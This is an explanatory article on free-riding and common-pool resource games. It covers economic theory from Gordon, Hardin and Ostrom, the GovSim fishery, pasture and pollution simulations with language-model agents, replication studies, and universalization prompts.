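# Sustainability and free-riding among language-model agents sharing resources and public goods

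## Shared resources, public goods and free-riding

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a program prompts repeatedly with the state of a game. Each time, the model returns an action, sometimes with a message or a memory note. Since about 2024, researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated fisheries, pastures, energy reserves and investment games to see whether the group preserves what its members share. Economists and political scientists developed the games much earlier to study people, and most of the terms in the newer experiments come from that work.

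The games involve common-pool resources and public goods, and it is hard to exclude anyone from either. A common-pool resource is a stock that many can draw from, such as fish in a lake, water in an aquifer or grass on a pasture. Each unit taken leaves less for the others, and the temptation is to take too much. A public good, such as street lighting or national defence, is funded by contributions and benefits all members, whether or not they contributed. One person's use leaves no less for others, but members are tempted to contribute too little.

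Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or contributions while giving little or nothing oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the incentive to free-ride tends to arise when a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, when contributing takes more from the giver than it returns, and when one member's choice hardly affects what the others choose. This description fits fisheries as well as street lamps, because members who limit their catch contribute to keeping fish in the lake for next year. If nobody holds back, nobody is free-riding, because there is no restraint to benefit from. So if agents in an experiment empty their lake in the first month, the group has failed, but the empty lake alone does not show that some members exploited the rest.

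### The linear public goods game

The standard laboratory model of a public good is a game in which players choose how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a version with 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. Four players each receive 20 tokens and make their choices simultaneously and anonymously. Each token in the project gives every player 0.4 tokens, including those who put in nothing.

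Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who gave a game of this family to language models, write the payoff of player i in a general form:

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n

Here e is the number of tokens each player starts with, cᵢ is what player i contributes, n is the number of players and α is the factor by which the project multiplies the contributions before dividing them equally. With four players and α = 1.6, each contributed token returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 to everyone. If each player either keeps everything or gives everything, the payoffs look like this:

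| Choices | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute, one keeps all | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes, three keep all | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

In the first row, each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. In the second row, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, and the free-rider also has the 20 tokens it kept.

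A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If everyone contributes everything, a player can raise its payoff from 32 tokens to 44 by keeping all its tokens instead, so full contribution is not an equilibrium. Zero contribution is one, because a player who gives all its tokens while the others give nothing drops from 20 to 8. Whatever the others do, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token it gives away, a net loss of 0.6.

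The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff, which here is 128 tokens when everyone contributes. Each contributed token loses its owner 0.6 but brings the other three players 1.2 between them, a net gain of 0.6 for the group. The dilemma exists only if α is between 1 and n. If α is below 1, contributing lowers the group's total payoff, so nobody should do it. If α is above n, contributors get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player would contribute.

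Group size affects the incentive to give because α is divided by n. If α stays at 1.6 and the group grows from 4 to 100, a player's return on its own token falls from 0.4 to 0.016, so it loses nearly all of what it gives. An experimenter can instead raise α with group size to keep this return constant. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* used a return of 0.3 per token for both groups of 10 and groups of 100. Giving nothing is still the equilibrium in both cases, but full contribution would bring each member 60 tokens in the smaller group and 600 in the larger. A finding that bigger groups cooperate less, or more, therefore means little without knowing whether the experimenter held α or the return per token fixed.

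### Why time changes the problem

Unlike in the token project, what the players leave behind in a lake grows. Suppose a lake starts with 80 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever the fishers leave doubles by the next year, up to that limit. They can take 40 tonnes every year forever, or 80 tonnes once.

Which plan is better depends on how much a player values future payoffs. The usual measure is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. A tonne next year is worth γ tonnes now, and a tonne in two years is worth γ². A catch of 40 tonnes a year forever is worth 40/(1 − γ). A sole owner of the lake with a discount factor of 0.95 would value that at 800 tonnes, ten times what emptying the lake would bring. The owner would prefer to empty it only if γ were below 0.5.

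If four fishers share the lake and each takes 10 tonnes a year, steady restraint is worth 10/(1 − γ) to each of them. A fisher who abandons restraint while the other three take their usual 10 tonnes can catch the remaining 50 at once, leaving no fish for anyone afterward. Restraint is worth more than this only if γ is above 0.8. With n fishers the threshold is n/(n + 1), so each additional fisher raises the patience that restraint requires, even though the lake and its fish are the same.

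Selfish users do not necessarily deplete a resource that regrows. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models sharing simulated resources, notes that even an agent that cares only about its own long-term total has to weigh today's harvest against later ones. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises mathematical work on self-interested users, which finds that sufficiently impatient users deplete the stock, while patient ones may be able to sustain it. This work rests on what game theorists call folk theorems, which show that if future payoffs carry enough weight, players can keep up a mutually beneficial pattern because anyone who breaks it stands to lose the benefits of later rounds. An experimenter who sees agents ruin a resource therefore cannot assume that they were serving their own interest,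 because they may have been acting against it as well as against the group's.

All of this assumes that there is always another round. If the players know which round is the last, fish left in the lake after it are worth nothing to them, so each takes as much as it can in that round. One round earlier, a tonne left in the lake doubles to two, but if four players then catch equal shares, the fisher who left it gets back only half a tonne. Leaving the tonne is then a contribution to a public good with a multiplier of 2 and a return of 0.5 to the contributor, so a selfish player takes the fish now. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It also predicts zero contributions from the start in the token game with a fixed number of rounds, though human players typically start with fairly high contributions that decline over time.

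This last-round effect means different things in the two kinds of game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the best possible result in a 20-round common-pool game comes when everyone holds back for 19 rounds and strips the stock in the twentieth. A sudden heavy harvest at the end of a fishery simulation can therefore be good management, at least by the game's scoring. In a public goods game, by contrast, keeping a token lowers the group's total as much in the final round as in the first.

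### From Gordon's fishery to Ostrom's communities

The lake above had a fixed number of fishers. The economist H. Scott Gordon asked what happens under open access, when anyone with a boat may join. A new boat goes out as long as its expected catch covers its costs. Its owner has no reason to consider how much it reduces the other boats' catch, because nobody charges for that loss. Boats keep arriving until the average catch just covers the cost of the trip, which eliminates the surplus, or rent, that the fishery could have earned. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people discuss as depletion or overexploitation at sea reflects this absence of rent. A year later, Anthony Scott compared open access with a fishery under a single owner, who has a reason to consider next year's fish. Scott added that an owner who cares only about the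 current season, with a discount factor of zero, will deplete the fishery as much as open access would.

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker later turned Gordon's model into a laboratory game. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool whose return depended on how much everybody put in. The group would have earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. The Nash equilibrium was 64, or 8 per player. Participants who could not talk to each other put in more than 64, so they earned less than the theory predicted for selfish players.

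Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) extended the problem from fisheries to groups in general. Olson argued against explaining a group's behaviour by adding up its members' interests, since all of them may want a result that none has an incentive to contribute to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olson elaborated David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. One remedy in Olson's account is to give contributors a private benefit, as a trade union does when it offers its members cheaper insurance.

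The best-known version of the argument is *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in which he asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. The owner of an extra animal receives all the money from its sale, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin was not the first to make this argument. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Gordon and Scott usually get the credit for the theory and that Hardin does not mention them. Hardin did acknowledge lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s. Karpoff, reviewing the later literature on property rights, finds the earlier economists' analysis more accurate than Hardin's. People remembered Hardin's pasture, though, and one of the scenarios that Piatti and colleagues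 built for language models is a shared pasture with sheep.

Hardin's herdsmen do not discuss how to manage their shared pasture. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases in which real users did talk, and described communities that had kept fisheries, forests and irrigation systems going for long periods without state control or private ownership, often by watching one another and penalising rule-breakers. Ostrom's research group screened more than 500 case studies for the few with usable records. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. Somebody chose to write up these cases, so the proportions are a poor guide to how a randomly chosen fishery would fare, but the cases do refute the idea that ruin is inevitable. The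 same research found that Hardin's prediction holds among users who do not know one another, cannot communicate effectively and so have no way to build agreements or norms. In experiments with language models, the experimenter decides how much of that isolation to impose through the prompt.

### How a language model becomes a player

The model only produces text, so a separate program runs the game. Each turn, the program sends the model a prompt that explains the rules and gives the current state, such as the size of the stock or the last round's contributions. The program then extracts a number from the model's reply, does the same for the other agents, applies the payoff formula or the regrowth rule, and starts the next round.

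A model begins each call with only the text in its prompt, so the prompt must include any information from earlier rounds that the model is to use. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each of their seven agents its own decisions, stated reasons and results from the previous five rounds, together with anonymised records of what the others had done. The agents could not talk, and the program shuffled their labels every round, which makes it hard to build a reputation or hold a grudge. Their situation was close to that of anonymous students in a laboratory experiment. Piatti and colleagues used a more elaborate architecture, known as generative agents, in which the program leads each agent through separate phases for harvesting and open discussion. This makes the agents' situation closer to that of people in a fishing village.

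The prompt may also specify what the agent is trying to do, or leave it open. Herrmann and colleagues paid their students real money, so tokens had value outside the game, whereas for a language model a token is just a word in a prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately suggested no goal, and Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid pushing the models towards either greed or cooperation. In those two studies, the behaviour reflects whatever the model brings from its training, quite possibly including what it has read about public goods games. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told every agent to maintain its own electricity service, so their study tests how well agents pursue a selfish aim they have been given. In all of these experiments, "free-riding" describes a pattern of choices without explaining why the model made them.

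An agent may also take too many fish because it has misjudged the sustainable catch. Willis and colleagues cite evidence that models can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying their moves. They try to reduce this problem by asking a model once for a strategy in ordinary language, then having the same model translate it into computer code that plays all the rounds. This also needs far fewer model queries than asking for a decision every turn, and it lets a developer read the strategy before using it. The method measures how a model plans before a game begins, which may differ from how it would respond in the middle of one.

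In most of the early experiments, every member of the group is a copy of the same model, an arrangement called self-play. This gives each model a score unaffected by other models, but the players may share habits and mistakes that a group of strangers would not. Researchers can instead form a mixed group, whose members run on different models or have different instructions.

Finally, researchers have to run the whole game more than once, because a model's text can vary between runs. Piatti and colleagues repeated every simulation with five random seeds, even though they had set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. Five runs are few enough that a single result can change the survival rate substantially. If a resource lasts to the end in three of the five, its survival rate is 60%, but one different result would have made it 40% or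 80%.

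## The GovSim simulation of a shared fishery

Piatti and colleagues called their simulation GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, and later researchers have reused its rules to test newer models. In the main version, five agents named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same language model and receive the same instructions. Each ton earns $1,000. The instructions tell each agent to optimise its income over many months, so an agent that follows them has a reason to preserve the fish stock.

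Each simulated month has the same steps:

1. The program tells each agent how much fish the lake holds, shows it its memories of earlier months and asks how many tons it wants to catch, from 0 to 100. The agents choose privately and simultaneously.
2. If the lake holds enough fish, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise the program hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents that still want more, until the lake is empty.
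3. A character called the mayor reads out what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each speaker can end the conversation or choose who speaks next.
4. Each agent writes down what it needs to remember from the conversation. It also draws general conclusions from its notes.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock has fallen below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and nobody can catch anything again.

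A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the lake collapses. The rules in the prompt include neither the twelve-month length nor the 5-ton limit, so the agents have no known last round to plan for. They also choose their first catch before anyone has spoken.

### How much the group can take

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold f(t) as the most the whole group can take in month t without leaving a smaller stock for month t + 1. If h(t) is the stock at the start of the month and the remaining fish double, then

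f(t) = max { x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

The threshold is half the stock. A full lake can yield 50 tons, or 10 per agent, while a lake of 60 tons can yield only 30, or 6 per agent. Taking exactly the threshold keeps the stock where it is, so a group that has run its lake down to 60 tons has to take less than 30 for the lake to recover.

A small excess is enough to ruin the lake. Suppose that the members of one group always ask for 10 tons each and the members of another always ask for 12:

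| Month | Stock at 10 tons each | Left after harvest | Stock at 12 tons each | Left after harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month. At 12 tons each, it holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents ask for 60 and empty it. By then they have caught an average of 32 tons each. At 11 tons each, the lake would last only one month longer.

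Agents that empty the lake in the first month split 100 tons, or 20 each, while agents that each catch 10 tons a month for all twelve months get 120 each. In *Kant-Q* (2026), which recreates the fishery for simple learning programs instead of language models, the programs settled on 10 tons a month and collected 120 each.

Collapse also hurts a selfish agent. If the other four take their usual 10 tons, a fifth can take the remaining 60 at once, but that is only half of the 120 tons it would get by taking 10 a month for a year. It does better by taking a little extra while the others take less to compensate. If one agent takes 14 tons a month and the others cut back to 9 to protect the lake, the lake still refills, and after twelve months the free-rider has 168 tons while the others have 108 each.

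### What the scores measure

Piatti and colleagues report six measures. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, so a group that empties its lake in the first month scores 1. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. Total gain is what an agent catches over a whole run.

Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tons, the result of taking 50 tons a month for a year. Immediate collapse gives 16.7%. The measure is capped at 100%, so a group that took 50 tons a month for eleven months and emptied the lake in the twelfth would still score 100%, despite catching an extra 50 tons.

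Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With n agents whose total gains are R₁ to Rₙ, the formula is

e = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n ΣᵢRᵢ)

A score of 100% means that everyone caught the same amount. The free-rider with 168 tons catches more than 1.5 times as much as each of its neighbours, but the group still scores 92%. Scores in the nineties, which are common in these experiments, therefore do not rule out free-riding. A group that catches all the fish in the first month also scores 100% if it divides them equally.

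Over-usage, the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, is the least dependable of the six measures. The published formula compares one agent's catch with f(t), the limit for the whole group, although the relevant limit for one agent is a fifth of that. Later researchers also obtained very different values from similar games. For Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, Piatti and colleagues report 39% and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports 100%, although the model emptied the lake within two months in both studies.

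### The pasture and the river

Two other versions use the same arithmetic in different settings. In the pasture version, the agents are shepherds who share 100 hectares of grass. Each flock that a shepherd sends to graze eats one hectare a month and saves its owner $1,000 in feed. The remaining grass then doubles, up to 100 hectares.

In the pollution version, the agents own factories along a river. Every pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water, and the share of clean water doubles at the end of each month. Ten flocks or ten pallets per agent are as sustainable as ten tons of fish. The underlying problem is the same, so if a model succeeds with the fish and fails with the sheep, the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

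### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, using models that companies had released by May 2024. These are the runs that lasted twelve months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All versions | Mean survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 months |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 months |
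| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 6.6 months |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 months |

The other eleven models never kept a resource going for the whole year. They were GPT-3.5, Claude-3 Haiku, Claude-3 Sonnet, Qwen-72B and all the Llama and Mistral models. Most of their groups collapsed in the first or second month, though Qwen-72B's groups lasted 3.4 months on average in the fishery.

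In some of these failures, the agents seem to have divided the lake equally rather than competed for fish. In the fishery, the agents running on Llama-2-70B all ended every run with exactly 20 tons, a fifth of the lake, so none of them was free-riding on the others. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak reasoning about long-term consequences, which they examined with separate tests of each model's skills.

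Successful groups also differed widely in how much they caught, which the survival rate doesn't show. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both sustained the fishery in all five runs, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 109 tons each and GPT-4o's only 71. GPT-4o's agents caught about 6 tons each a month when they could safely have taken 10. The worked example in the prompt also has five fishers taking 30 tons in total, or 6 each, which may be a coincidence. Claude-3 Opus had a lower survival rate in the fishery and caught even less, 56 tons per agent.

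### How far to trust five runs

With so few runs, the ranking at the top is uncertain. GPT-4o had one more successful run than Claude-3 Opus and two more than GPT-4-turbo. If the fifteen runs were independent draws from one process, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4o's 53.3% would be about 30% to 75%. Even a perfect score in five runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that succeeded 60% of the time would get one in about one of every thirteen sets of five runs.

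The gap between the best and worst models is much harder to explain by chance. Eleven models failed in all fifteen of their runs, and most did so almost immediately.

The five runs were also less independent than they might appear, because at temperature zero the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that some randomness remained, because the software that runs the models does not always give identical results and the researchers could not control the companies' servers. A single changed word early in a conversation can lead to a different agreement and a different harvest. The five runs therefore show small variations on each model's most probable behaviour and do not show how often the same model would fail at a higher temperature.

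### Why the fishery was easier

Across all the models, 16 fishery runs lasted twelve months, compared with 5 pasture runs and 4 pollution runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to think about only one quantity, the fish. A shepherd has to connect sheep with grass, and a factory owner has to connect widgets with clean water. GPT-4-turbo's results fit this explanation well, since it survived every fishery run and no pasture run, but Claude-3 Opus did slightly better in the pasture than in the fishery.

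A larger experiment found the same order of difficulty. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games of each version with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from February 2026, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could see past harvests but could not talk. With a standard prompt that asks the model to reason before it acts, the groups lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 in the pollution version. Piatti and colleagues' small samples are therefore unlikely to explain why the other two versions were harder than the fishery. The difference could still reflect familiarity as well as the number of quantities involved, since overfishing is a more common example than pallets of widgets in writing about shared resources.

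Yuan and colleagues also found that the reasoning instructions mattered as much as the story. With the same model and fishery, average survival was 3.5 months when the prompt told agents to infer one another's intentions, and 11.9 months when it told them to work out from the shared situation how to divide the resource. Under the first prompt, an agent that expected the others to harvest heavily had a reason to harvest first. A GovSim result therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and changing the prompt can make a failing model succeed nearly always.

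### What the replications found

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. The fishery again survived all twelve months in every run with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and again collapsed within two months with GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the four Llama models they tested. The successful models' catches were also close to the original results. GPT-4o's agents averaged 71.3 tons, compared with 71.4 in 2024, while the average for GPT-4-turbo's agents rose from 109 tons to the full 120.

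The team's figures for some of the failed groups need more caution. They show an average gain of 30 tons per agent for Llama-2-7B after one month, but five agents sharing 100 tons would average only 20. The team also left out the Claude models and the larger Qwen models because of their cost, so it did not recheck Claude-3 Opus's unusual results or the one open model that had sometimes succeeded.

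Among the models that Curvo and colleagues added, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, sustained the fish stock in every run and collected 119.4 tons per agent. No open-weight model in the original study did nearly as well. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, depleted the stock in the first month, and both small Qwen2.5 models failed too. These results fit the original claim that only the largest models succeed.

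Other replications weakened that claim. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, then added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size but cost more to run.

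Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, focused on recent small open models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could sustain the resource. The model has about 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many, failed in every run of the original experiment. Size predicted success among the models of early 2024, but a smaller model can also succeed. Silverio and colleagues attribute this result to improvements in model design and in training models to follow instructions.

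### A house full of trash

Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version in which the shared stock is harmful. The agents share a house where trash accumulates, and removing it takes an agent's time and resources. If too much piles up, the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe the game as mathematically equivalent to the fishery.

Nearly all the models did well. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B had failed in the fishery within two months, but here they lasted twelve months in every run. Llama-2-7B averaged eleven months. Only two models did clearly worse. Mistral-7B averaged eight months, and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B failed at once.

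Curvo and colleagues connect this result with loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They also noticed that agents in the house often discussed taking turns, which the fishers did not do, and they suggest that the models picked up this habit from human writing about household chores. This second explanation does not depend on loss aversion. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the trash version changes both the setting and whether the resource is beneficial or harmful.

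The direction of the models' mistakes may also partly explain the result. Models that fail in the fishery choose numbers that are too large, so they catch too many fish. If agents in the house choose how much trash to remove, the same habit protects the group. The agents are also making a sacrifice that benefits everyone, which is more like contributing to a public good than sharing a stock of fish. Success in the house is therefore poor evidence that a model understands how a shared resource regrows.

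### The lake in Japanese

For another test, Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery instructions into Japanese with the translation program DeepL, and a Japanese speaker checked part of the result. They expected that Japanese text might lead models to cooperate more because Japanese culture emphasizes the group.

The outcomes hardly changed when the instructions were in Japanese. DeepSeek-V3 still survived for twelve months and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in the first month, while GPT-4o lasted eleven months instead of twelve. DeepSeek-V3's agents took 86 tons each, down from 119 in English, and GPT-4o's took 87, up from 71. Curvo and colleagues published no measure of variation for the Japanese runs, so these differences may be due to chance. Even if they are real, one model fishing less and another fishing more does not support the idea that Japanese instructions make models more cooperative.

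### Newer models

By 2026, a model of moderate size could sustain a shared resource for a simulated year. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the motives of people who use AI. They then placed one copy trained on documents about helpful users with four reference agents in a twelve-month common-pool simulation. Fourteen of 15 such groups sustained the resource. In Piatti and colleagues' earlier runs, Qwen-72B, an older model from the same family with more than twice as many parameters, never sustained the resource for the full year.

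*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all survived twelve rounds in each of five runs of a game derived from GovSim. In that game, however, the group earns the most by extracting nothing, so restraint does not reduce its income as it would in the fishery. This may be why GPT-4o-mini succeeded there but emptied Curvo and colleagues' lake in the first month.

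*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies a variant in which the agents govern themselves, so it does not test the original game.

No one appears to have published runs of the original game with GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the strongest current models. They could improve only a little on older models in the fishery, because GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 have already reached or nearly reached the maximum of 120 tons per agent. The pasture and pollution versions would be more informative, because no model in the original study survived every run of either.

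## Asking agents what happens if everyone takes more

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models that failed in GovSim could not work out how their catches would affect the stock. To make the consequences more obvious, they used universalization, an idea from moral psychology that means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it.

### From Kant to a fishing hook

Universalization is at the core of Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. His 1785 categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) groups universalization with other kinds of reasoning in which people work out what everyone affected could agree to.

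Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Asking literally "What if everybody did that?" would rule out too much. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nobody thinks it wrong to be one. Everyone is free to become a dentist and few want to, so the freedom does no harm. On this account, a judgment should depend on how many people would act if they felt free to.

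The team tested this with a fishing dilemma. Twenty vacationers are fishing sustainably in a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that none of the others will. In one version the others have no interest in it, and in another they would all like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. John's choice was acceptable to 76% of participants when nobody else was interested, but to only 44% when everyone was. People who consider only the actual consequences should judge both cases alike, because John's hook does no damage in either.

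Another experiment kept the neighbours' behaviour the same and varied how many people could use the hook without harming the fish. With no limit, 93% of participants accepted John's choice, compared with 51% when more than five users would make the fish population collapse.

Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone judges an action acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

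Here nᵢ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is everyone's combined welfare if n people act. The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets a general bias towards disapproval. If everyone would be worse off if people felt free to act, U(0) is larger than U(nᵢ) and the probability falls.

Some philosophers in Kant's tradition condemn only actions that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them. To test whether people reason this way, Levine and colleagues asked participants about John, who runs a tour boat and could use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many boats used it. Losing the fish would not hurt John's business, so this view would not condemn his using the oil. But 71% of participants approved of his using it when the fishermen had no interest in the oil, and only 42% approved when they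 did, so people also considered the fishermen's welfare.

Many people do not seem to universalize. When the team varied the number of interested neighbours, 55% of participants approved of John's choice every time and 18% disapproved every time. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish population would begin to suffer. Children between 4 and 11 showed a similar sensitivity, although the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought this kind of reasoning appeared only in adults and usually required training in philosophy.

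### A sentence in the agent's memory

Max Kleiman-Weiner worked on both the hook experiments and GovSim. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory. For the fishery, the sentence includes the warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The program replaces F with a number that depends on the current stock.

Piatti and colleagues define F as the sustainability threshold f(t), which is 50 tons for the whole group when the lake is full. That would not work as a limit for each agent, because five agents could then take 250 tons. The published prompt for the pollution version gives a limit of 10 pallets per factory owner, a fifth of the group's threshold, so the program presumably used each agent's share in the other versions too. If so, every agent had the number 10 in its prompt before choosing its first catch.

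The team tested 14 models with the sentence, leaving out Claude-3 Opus because of its cost. On average, groups survived 4 months longer, each agent gained 29 more units of the resource, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. These averages exclude GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery, where both already survived the full year. The increases in gain and efficiency are the same result on two scales, because 29 is about 24% of the maximum gain of 120.

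The published survival rates imply that 17 of 210 runs lasted twelve months without the sentence and 78 did with it. The effect varied widely by model and version. This table shows how many of five runs lasted the full year, before and after the change:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 5 |
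| Llama-3-70B | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The original results label the third row GPT-4, but its starting values match those of GPT-4-turbo.

Llama-3-70B went from failing every run to surviving every run in the fishery and the pollution version, but its groups still stripped the pasture in the first month. The wording may partly explain this, since the pasture sentence mentions flocks, the grass they eat and the grass still available, while the fishery sentence mentions only fish.

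### A moral principle or a quota

The sentence added to the prompt gives a number and states what will happen if everyone exceeds it. It contains no question and no mention of right or wrong, although *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the change as prompting models to ask the Kantian question. Sydney Levine told MIT News that universalization seems to be a way for people to figure out which actions are sustainable in their community. The agents in GovSim have less to figure out because the added sentence already gives them the sustainable limit.

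Participants in the hook experiments also knew the limit from the story, but they had to decide for themselves whether it mattered for John, whose hook would do no damage. A GovSim agent can often skip this step. If the other four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, every ton the fifth takes beyond 10 reduces next month's stock. The agent can object to that harm without imagining the others doing the same.

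An agent that asks the Kantian question would still need arithmetic to find the right catch. Suppose it looks for the monthly catch that would serve it best if all five agents took the same amount. At 20 tons, each agent gets 20 and the lake is empty. At 11 tons, the lake lasts four months and each gets 39 in total. At 10 tons, each gets 120 over the year. Without this arithmetic, taking 20 tons each sounds as fair as taking 10. The agents in GovSim at least have identical positions. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, studies what economists call Kantian behaviour in dilemmas where the players' positions differ, so it is less obvious what "the same" action would be.

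GPT-4o's catch in the fishery also suggests that the sentence works as a quota. With the sentence in memory, its agents raised their annual catch from about 71 tons each to 117. A reminder to consider the group would be unlikely to make cautious agents fish more, but a figure of 10 tons a month could. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught exactly 120 tons each in every run, which is what they would catch by taking 10 tons every month.

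*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) raises a similar concern about a game in which a group must reach a collective target. A prompt that gives both the target and the number of rounds may suggest an equal division of the burden. Agents that reproduce this division look cooperative even if they do not respond to what the others do.

Two replications tried to separate the effect of the original sentence's numerical instruction from that of its principle. Silverio and colleagues confirmed that the sentence helps but attribute most of the improvement to the numerical instruction. They also tested prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning, and explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts. They used small open models, which may need more help with the calculation than larger ones.

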